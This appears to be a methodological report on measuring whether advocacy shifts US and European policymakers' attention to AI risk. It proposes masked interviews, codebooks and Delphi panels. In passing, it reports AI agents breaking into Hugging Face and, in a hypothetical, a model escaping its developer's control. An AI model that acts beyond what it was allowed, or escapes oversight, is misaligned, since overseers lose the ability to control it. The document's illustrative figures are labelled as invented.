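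Frames can also stay the same through large events. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined how European Parliament documents described AI from 2020 to 2024. According to CAIS's summary of their findings, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had little effect on narratives that politicians can govern AI and that it needs coordinated rules. Formal documents may change more slowly than conversation because committees reuse agreed language, so interviews with members in those years might have found more change.

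The period after the study ends is harder to interpret. In March 2026 two of the Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9 for a package that would delay some rules on high-risk AI (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that amendments to the package a month earlier had shown a clear divide between left and right. Centrists and conservatives wanted to exempt industrial uses of AI, while progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement. Amendments reflect what members want more closely than final votes do, because members may vote for a compromise they are willing to accept.

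### Events that moved AI up the agenda in 2026

Many things other than advocacy could explain any rise in attention to AI between April and October 2026. The table lists the main ones, and the effects in its last column are inferences.

| When (2026) | Event | What it could change without any advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| March | The White House asks Congress for a framework that overrides state laws | Raises the salience of preemption |
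| Spring | War with Iran and disputes over government funding | Crowds AI off any list of three top issues |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Raises salience; makes loss of control and cyberattack the obvious frames |
| Early September | A researcher resigns from Anthropic, an AI company, and warns that AI could kill everyone | Raises salience; brings in the extinction frame |
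| Mid-September | Heads of AI companies warn of the dangers and accept outside scrutiny | Makes slowing down a respectable position |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" | May reduce pressure for a law; puts the term into official use |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | Replaces members, and changes what candidates say |

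Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) describes the first two together. The president had released his roadmap in March, but Congress returned in April to an agenda full of Iran and the budget. Only 11 percent of aides that month thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass, so the president's request had evidently not been enough to convince most of them.

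The summer looks different. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked members' proposals to fears that developers were losing control of their models after recent cyber incidents, presumably including the Hugging Face breach. Semafor reported that the Anthropic researcher's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on a safety bill with the majority leader, John Thune. These are journalists' accounts of causes, based partly on unnamed sources, so they carry the same risk as the European MPs' beliefs about the media, although they do refer to particular people and bills.

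The Obernolte–Trahan draft strengthens the case that events moved the issue. The draft was public in June, before the breach and the September warnings, but WYSO reports that leaders of both parties had met it and similar efforts "with a shrug" earlier in the year. By mid-September, some members had found a new urgency. The events probably explain that urgency, while the content of the proposals came from people who had worked on them for months or years. A funder whose grantees helped write such drafts could therefore claim credit for the text, but not for the timing.

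Some of the events are hard to classify as results of advocacy. Jeffries justified his call for action by pointing to what "leading AI voices" were saying. Those warnings would be partly a foundation's work if its grantees had spent years persuading people inside AI companies to speak up, but not if the company heads were reacting to their own security failures. Nobody outside the companies can tell from the speeches which happened, so interviews with the people who drafted the statements would be more useful than a count of the statements.

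In the same months, Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards and has ties to political spending committees, pressed candidates to state their positions, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A candidate who talks about AI safety in October may be responding to the breach, to voters, or to political spending.

Despite the urgency, lawmakers had found little common ground on what to do about AI by the time Congress left for the elections, according to *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026). On 7 October a Reuters/Ipsos poll, relayed by Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. The poll does not contradict the aides who expected in April that AI would decide few votes, because people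 can want regulation when a pollster raises the subject and still vote on the price of food. Only an open-ended question about the most important problem would show how high AI had risen among voters' concerns.

The accord also makes it harder to measure framing by counting words. "Superintelligence" was a term used by campaigners and researchers, and ControlAI's British signatories put their names to it. After 29 September, a member of Congress who says "super intelligence" may be expressing a fear of extinction or just using the title of the president's agreement, so a coder will have to read the rest of the sentence to tell which.

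## How to run these methods on frontier-AI governance

In early December 2026 an American group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all development of frontier AI, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Its model is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Funders of such campaigns will want to know within a year or so whether anything has changed in Washington, but Congress may well not have passed a law by then.

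Suppose a foundation pays for a different campaign, beginning on 1 April 2027, to warn federal policymakers that companies could lose control of advanced AI systems. The campaign asks Congress to require "recapture drills", in which a developer must show inspectors that it can find and stop a copy of its model running outside its control. The foundation wants to know whether the campaign has led policymakers to pay more attention to loss of control or to describe it differently.

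The study below is a proposal that nobody has run, and all its results are illustrative. There is some evidence for the techniques and checks it combines. The evaluator interviews about ten well-placed people a month throughout 2027, with the first three months as a baseline. She applies the same codebook to the interviews and to public statements by members of Congress. She also debriefs the campaign after certain events, and at the end asks a Delphi panel to judge the assembled evidence.

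The campaign cannot claim to have introduced the idea of losing control of AI. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes Congress returning from its summer recess to urgent warnings that AI could spin out of control. WPXI reports that in December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that many experts say "we cannot control" the technology. The evaluator can therefore look only for a rise in an existing concern and for new details, such as the term "recapture drill", which is useful because nobody else is using it.

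### When AI is already on everyone's list

If almost every leader already names AI among the top three issues, the share naming it cannot rise much. This may now be the case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

But leaders may still put other issues ahead of AI. In CBS News' *New House members say affordability, holding Trump administration accountable are top priorities*, newly elected members of both parties talked mostly about the cost of living. Even Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI law, said lowering it was most important. A pilot of ten interviews would help show whether asking leaders for their top three issues can measure a rise in AI's priority. It can if three people name AI, but if nine do, there is almost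 no room left for an increase.

The evaluator should next ask which concerns about AI come up, and let people name as many as they like. She should count catastrophic risk, jobs, children's safety, energy and competition with China separately. She should also split catastrophic risk into loss of control and misuse, since a senator who worries about terrorists using AI to design a virus may never have thought about a model escaping its developer's control.

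These concerns compete for attention. In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, set off a push in Congress for tighter controls on chip sales to China. An aide interviewed that month would probably have brought up China first and might not have mentioned loss of control at all. Publishing the counts for every concern would let readers see when one has displaced another.

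### Defining "unconnected" in a field full of ties

Political spending on AI makes it harder in Washington to follow Coffman and Reed's rule that at least half the bellwethers should be unconnected to the issue. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival political networks. Public First, whose funders include the Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of the 17 it backed for Congress won. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants lighter rules. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Up to 51 of the 535 members of Congress therefore had direct help from one of the networks, not counting any ties through their aides' former jobs.

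A person can reasonably be counted as unconnected if their current job is not mainly about technology and, in the past three years, they have not worked for, lobbied for or taken money from an AI developer, an AI policy group or a foundation that funds one. Aides to the 51 members count as connected.

The evaluator can find many ties in public records before the interview. Molly White's *Election results* tracks how candidates backed or opposed by AI and cryptocurrency political committees fared. Bloomberg Government has mapped the companies and lobbying firms trying to shape AI rules. A House Ethics Committee (2026) filing includes an invitation to an AI seminar that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held for senior congressional staff. A seminar is a much weaker tie than a salary, so the evaluator should record the kind and date of each tie, then check whether the results change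 under a stricter definition of a tie.

The evaluator should not infer people's views from their ties. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

Each quarter's 30 interviews could come from these groups, with at least 20 people unconnected:

| Group | Interviews per quarter | How to choose them |
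|---|---|---|
| Chiefs of staff and legislative directors in members' offices | 14 | Random draw from all 535 offices, in proportion to party and chamber |
| Committee staff | 4 | Random draw, half from committees that don't handle AI |
| White House and department officials | 4 | Nominations from people outside AI policy |
| Journalists who cover Congress as a whole | 3 | Nominations, with a spread of outlets |
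| Lobbyists for other industries | 3 | Random draw from the lobbying register |
| Researchers and foundation staff outside AI | 2 | Nominations |

Bellwether studies usually rely on nominations, but Congress publishes a complete list of its offices, so an evaluator can sample from that list at random and calculate a meaningful margin of error. The sample should include only senior staff. HillFaith puts the number of congressional aides at 12,000 and their average age at 27, so a sample of all aides would be mostly junior.

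If each office has one chief of staff and one legislative director, there are about 1,070 people to draw from, and the study needs 56 of them in a year. Punchbowl News polled 85 senior aides in less than three weeks in November 2025, and about half of them had worked in Congress for more than ten years. An interview takes longer than an online poll, so more people will refuse. The evaluator should record who refuses, in case offices tired of hearing about AI drop out.

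### Concealing the topic honestly

An aide who gets a call from an AI policy group will know the call is about AI. The evaluator should therefore hire an interviewing firm that has clients in many fields and no AI projects on its website. The invitation could leave out any mention of technology and describe "a study of what federal policymakers expect to spend their time on in the new Congress", which is true because the interview starts with that question.

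Some offices will want to know who is funding the interview. The interviewer should tell them, then mark the interview as unmasked so that the evaluator can analyse it separately. If the foundation funds only AI policy, its name will reveal the topic.

The interview should also cover a second subject, such as health care, in the same detail, with the two subjects in random order. Aides will then find it harder to guess which one matters to the client. The second subject also serves as a comparison, because if people start to list more concerns about both, they have probably just become more talkative.

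At the end of the interview, the interviewer names the funder, explains the study's purpose, identifies any invented items and offers to delete the person's answers. This is fair to interviewees, but they now know the topic, so the evaluator cannot use them again, and they may tell their colleagues. The evaluator can ask them to keep the topic to themselves until the study ends, and ask each new interviewee to guess it before it is revealed. If 4 out of 30 guess correctly in the first quarter and 15 out of 30 in the third, word has spread.

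### Ten interviews a month

If interviews continue throughout the year, the evaluator can see when a change began and what happened just before it. The Harvard group waited three years between its waves of interviews in California, but events in AI policy can move much faster. Huang resigned on 12 November and was back in his job 11 days later.

Ten interviews a month are too few to interpret each month separately, because one person's answer moves the result by 10 percentage points. The evaluator should combine the months into periods separated by the campaign's launch and by major events. For example, if a developer admitted in early June 2027 that it had lost control of a model for several days, a new period would start then.

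| Period in 2027 | What was happening | Interviews | Named loss of control when asked about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Before the campaign | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| April–May | Campaign only | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| June–August | Campaign and the incident | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| September–December | Campaign, with the incident fading | 40 | 15 (38%) |

During the nine months of the campaign, 36 of 90 people (40 percent) named loss of control, up from 20 percent before it. The 95 percent interval for the rise is about 2 to 38 percentage points. The table shows no rise until the June incident, so an evaluator who compared only the 20 and 40 percent figures might give the campaign too much credit. The campaign may still have had an effect in April and May, since 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. It may also have taught aides to see the incident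 as a loss of control rather than a hacking problem.

To separate the campaign's effect from that of the news, the evaluator needs people who followed the same news but did not hear from the campaign. She can get them if the campaign agrees to brief congressional offices in random order. The campaign would set aside the 30 or so offices it most needs, such as those of party leaders and committee chairs, and visit them whenever it liked. It would brief 140 randomly chosen offices between April and September, and wait until October to brief another 140. At the end of September, the evaluator would compare how many members of Congress in each group had publicly described loss of control of AI as a problem.

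If the true shares were 5 percent without a briefing and 15 percent with one, two groups of 140 would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The number of meetings is realistic, since Akash, working alone, held at least 50 in two months in 2023. Aides in different offices talk to each other, so some of the effect would reach the unbriefed group and make the campaign look weaker than it was. The comparison would also measure only the effect of the briefings, not of press coverage or a television advertisement, which reach both groups.

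### A quarter of the House is new

McMorris (2026) reports in *House Freshmen Arrive After 2026 Democratic Wave* that at least 109 new members will join the House in January 2027, the largest incoming class since 1933. Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers. If the evaluator takes her baseline after members are sworn in on 3 January, she will be following nearly the same people all year. But a foundation that has been paying for advocacy since 2025 will want to compare the new Congress with the old one, so she will have to separate the effects of turnover from those of persuasion.

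Suppose 44 of the House's 435 members described loss of control as a problem in 2026, and 83 do so in 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 326 members who stayed | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| 109 seats that changed hands | 14 | 42 | +28 |
| Whole House | 44 | 83 | +39 |

At most 11 of the 39 additional members could have changed their minds in office. The other 28 came from the election, and some of those newcomers needed no persuading. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. If the foundation's donors also gave to Public First, they may have helped elect such members, but interviews about persuasion will not measure that separate contribution.

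The evaluator should track people rather than seats, because a senator who is new to a seat may already have a long public record. McMorris lists Andy Barr, a former House member, among the incoming senators. Boston 25 News' *Dreams, desks and selfies* reports that Sherrod Brown, who served in the Senate for 18 years, is returning two years after losing his seat. The evaluator can use both men's records as baselines. For newcomers without such a record, she can use what they said as candidates.

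For the policymaker ratings, five people would score about 60 members in January and again in December, on a support scale that includes "opposed" and "don't know". Two raters could come from the campaign, two from outside AI policy and one from a group that opposes new rules. To measure persuasion, the evaluator would use each member's January influence score for both rounds. Influence may shift during the year because Democrats have not settled whether to create a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction.

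### The questions

The interview would take about 30 minutes.

| Step | Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are the people who make federal policy spending most of their time on? What else? | Attention to AI |
| 2 | When AI comes up, what do people raise? What else? (Then the same for health care, or the reverse.) | Attention to each concern |
| 3 | Think of the last conversation you had about the first of those. When was it, and how did the other person describe the problem? | Framing |
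| 4 | Where did you first hear it described that way? Who has contacted your office about it? | Possible causes |
| 5 | Which of these bills and groups have you heard of? What do they do? | Familiarity, with invented items as a check |
| 6 | Some people worry that a company could lose control of an AI system. What do your colleagues make of that? | Framing after a prompt |
| 7 | Should Congress act on it? Whatever your own view, what is the chance out of 100 that it will do so before the next election? | Support and forecast, kept apart |
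| 8 | What do you think this study was about? | Whether the masking worked |

Only the first two steps measure unprompted attention. An interviewer who asks every step will learn the topic from the later ones on her first call. One person should therefore ask steps 1 to 4 and then hand the call to a colleague, so that the first interviewer never learns which AI concern the client cares about.

Step 4 matters because other organisations are promoting messages similar to the campaign's. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September 2026 to urge them to act, according to LaCasse. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urges Congress to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. An aide who worries about losing control of AI may have got the idea from either organisation or the news rather than from the campaign.

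For step 5, the evaluator could list three real proposals and one invented one. The real ones might be the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports, and the proposed superintelligence ban covered in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The invented one could be a "Model Deposit Act" requiring developers to give the Library of Congress a copy of each model.

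The invented bill must not resemble anything under discussion, so it can't involve independent audits, incident reports or a "kill switch" for AI systems, since lawmakers have proposed all three. The evaluator should search new bills and drafts every month and replace the invented bill if somebody introduces a similar one.

Invented organisations are harder to name in this field because real groups share the same few words. If the evaluator made up a "Center for AI Safety Standards", people thinking of a real group would say they had heard of it. A name such as the "Marlowe Forum" avoids this, if no real group has that name. If 18 of 60 people say they know the campaign and 9 of 60 say they know the Marlowe Forum, the correction for false claims used in the preschool example gives an estimate of about 11 people who really know the campaign.

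### The codebook

The evaluator writes the codebook before the first interview and applies it to the interviews, floor speeches, hearing questions and press releases. A statement can have more than one code.

| Code | Use it when the speaker says that | Do not use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems may act in ways their developers can't stop or predict | "AI is moving too fast", or "super intelligence" as part of the name of the president's accord |
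| Misuse | People or governments may use AI for attacks | Attacks that a system carries out against its developer's wishes |
| Jobs | AI may cost people work or lower their pay | General remarks about inequality |
| Children's safety | AI products may harm children | Remarks about "our children's future" |
| Energy | Data centres may raise bills or strain the grid | Complaints about noise or land |
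| China | China may overtake the United States or obtain its technology | Other foreign policy |
| Unspecified harm | AI is dangerous, without saying how | Anything that fits a code above |

Coders separately record which remedy the speaker favours, such as a ban, compulsory audits, voluntary measures or none, and whether the speaker mentions recapture drills. This separates framing from policy, which Protagonist's categories for the nuclear evaluation did not do.

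Real statements show why the rules need to be specific. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, said after the election that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". He might have meant chatbots that harm teenagers or human extinction. Under these rules, the statement counts as unspecified harm unless the rest of it clarifies his meaning. Sanders's remark that experts say "we cannot control" AI counts as loss of control, and his proposed ban counts as the remedy.

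An assistant first removes dates from the statements and replaces the names of events with "[incident]" or "[hearing]". Two people then code every statement separately, in random order and without knowing its date. Coders may still recognise the period, so the evaluator should ask them to guess it for a sample of statements. If they usually guess correctly, the coding was not blind, and the evaluator should say so in the results.

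Before the study starts, the coders practise on about 50 public statements from the autumn of 2026. The evaluator clarifies any rule they apply differently, then makes no further changes to the codebook. She can't publish it in advance without revealing the topic, but she can leave a dated copy with a university library or a lawyer.

Members of Congress say less in public during recess, so a monthly count of their statements about loss of control would drop every August. The evaluator should instead report the share of members' statements about AI that describe it as a problem of control.

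### Debriefs and the final panel

If the campaign chooses when to hold debriefs, it will tend to hold them after successes. The evaluator should therefore list the triggers in advance:

- a committee schedules a hearing or vote on a bill that deals with loss of control
- a company or government discloses that a developer lost control of a system
- a party leader or the president publicly changes position on frontier AI
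- a sponsor publishes a new version of a major AI bill

The last of these may happen soon. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, and would add audits for AI systems that help build new ones. If she added a requirement for recapture drills in 2027, a debrief soon afterwards would record who had asked for it and when. The evaluator could then compare the bill's wording with the campaign's drafts.

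Incidents may also lead to bursts of activity in Congress. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, plans to help lawmakers respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. If there are several triggers a month, a debrief after each would take up the advocates' time, so the evaluator should hold at most one a month, within ten working days of the latest trigger. She should still hold one in any quarter without a trigger, because a lack of activity is also evidence.

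She would interview the campaign's members separately first, ask about every meeting with an official, and then seal and date the notes.

In January 2028, two Delphi panels of nine people would separately judge the campaign's contribution. The panellists might include former committee staff, reporters, lobbyists for other industries and political scientists, but could not include anyone the campaign or the foundation has paid. Each would get the same file, containing the monthly interview counts, the coded public record, a timeline of events, and the debrief claims with any evidence for or against them. The evaluator would leave her own conclusions out of the file.

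The file should describe three organisations in the same format: the campaign, a rival such as OpenAI, and a real group that did not work on loss of control. The panellists should not be told which organisation's funder commissioned the study. If they give the third group nearly as much credit as the campaign, their scores are weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

Over two rounds, panellists score the evidence for each step from briefing to changed language to new bill text, giving a lowest, a best and a highest estimate. The evaluator also asks them to predict how many of the next 30 interviewees will mention loss of control. She can check their predictions by continuing the interviews until March.

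### Reading the results

The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as movement. For the interviews, it could be that the share of interviewees who name loss of control, across the nine months of the campaign, is at least 20 percentage points above the baseline. With 30 interviews before the launch and 90 after it, a smaller rise could easily be due to chance. For the public record, it could be a rise of at least 10 points, lasting three months, in the share of statements about AI that concern loss of control.

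| Interviews | Public record | What probably happened | What it implies about the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Moves | Attention to loss of control really rose | It may have contributed. The claim is strong if the rise began before any major incident, or if members briefed early moved more than members briefed late |
| Move | Doesn't move | Insiders are discussing the issue before acting on it, or are repeating the news | It may have won attention but not action. Set a date, perhaps six months later, by which bills or hearings should appear |
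| Don't move | Moves | A few champions are speaking more often, or newcomers who already cared have arrived | It may have helped its allies without reaching anyone else. Count how many different members spoke, and how many are new |
| Don't move | Doesn't move | Nothing changed, or the change was too small for the study to detect | There is no evidence of an effect. The campaign may have kept the issue alive while others crowded it out, but it needs separate evidence for that claim |

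In the illustrative results, the interview answers changed only after the June incident. If the public record changed at the same time, and the members briefed early spoke no more about control than the rest, the foundation should conclude that the incident raised the issue. If only the briefed aides talked about recapture drills, though, the campaign would have had some effect on the proposed solution, even with no visible effect on attention.

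The evaluator should also read the table for framing, meaning how respondents describe the problem. If the share naming loss of control stays at 20 percent, but those people used to describe a robot uprising and now describe a company that can't find its own model, the campaign may have changed how they understand the problem.

### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Few people in Congress work on AI policy, so a job title may be enough to identify an interviewee. In Punchbowl News' poll tables for November 2025, 4 percent of the 22 Senate aides were between 57 and 75 years old, which is one person. An interview reveals far more about a respondent than a poll does. The evaluator should publish no figures for groups smaller than five and paraphrase any quotation that colleagues might recognise. She should keep names separate from answers, and neither the foundation nor the campaign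 should see the notes or learn whom she interviewed. A campaign that knew the names would be tempted to lobby those people.

She should not promise complete secrecy, because a subpoena could reach her files. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have promised investigations that cover AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Deleting recordings on a fixed schedule once the coders have finished would limit what anyone could obtain, but she can't start deleting after a request arrives. She should protect the policymaker ratings most carefully, since a leaked list of "influential opponents" could damage the campaign and everyone who did the scoring.

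The foundation's money may also come from people with a stake in the findings. Amodei helps fund a group that campaigns for stricter rules and runs a company that those rules would cover. A foundation that holds shares in an AI company, or shares donors with a political committee, should disclose this in the published evaluation. The foundation's contract with the evaluator should let her publish whatever she finds. Somebody who opposes new AI rules should comment on the codebook before the study begins and on the panel's file before the panellists see it. The evaluator also has an interest in pleasing the foundation, because she may hope for another contract. The dated codebook and thresholds make it harder for her to bend the results in its favour.

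### Brussels, London and state capitals

In Brussels, the European Commission proposes laws, so its officials should make up a larger share of the sample, alongside advisers to the European Parliament's political groups and diplomats from the member states. The opening question has to name an institution, because the Commission and the Parliament may be working on different issues. The EU's AI Act already uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. An official who uses the term may mean loss of control, cyberattacks or something else, so the interviewer must ask for an example. Coders will need practice statements in several languages.

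National governments negotiate largely in private, so the public record will consist mainly of the Parliament's amendments and debates. The evaluator can ask several informants to place each government on a scale from 0 to 100, the method used for the European dataset. Turnover is less of a problem, because the next European Parliament election is not due until 2029.

The UK government controls most of Parliament's time, so interviews with ministers' advisers and senior civil servants are more informative than interviews with backbench MPs. There are fewer of these advisers and officials to ask, so five interviews a month may be the limit. The 125 or more legislators who have signed ControlAI's statement, and their staff, should count as connected. Select committee reports and written questions to ministers would replace floor speeches as the main public record.

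A state capital may have only about a hundred suitable people, and ten masked interviews a month would use them up within a year. It would be more practical to do fifteen interviews before the legislative session and fifteen after it, and to rely more on hearings, bills and lobbying registers. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2026, so an invented bill would probably resemble a real one, and the evaluator should invent only an organisation.

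Turnover can also look like a loss of support. Wiener and Rutinel are leaving their state legislatures for Congress, so a count of champions in Sacramento or Denver would fall even though neither man has changed his mind. Democrats also took full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues, so the ratings in those states need a new baseline in January 2027.
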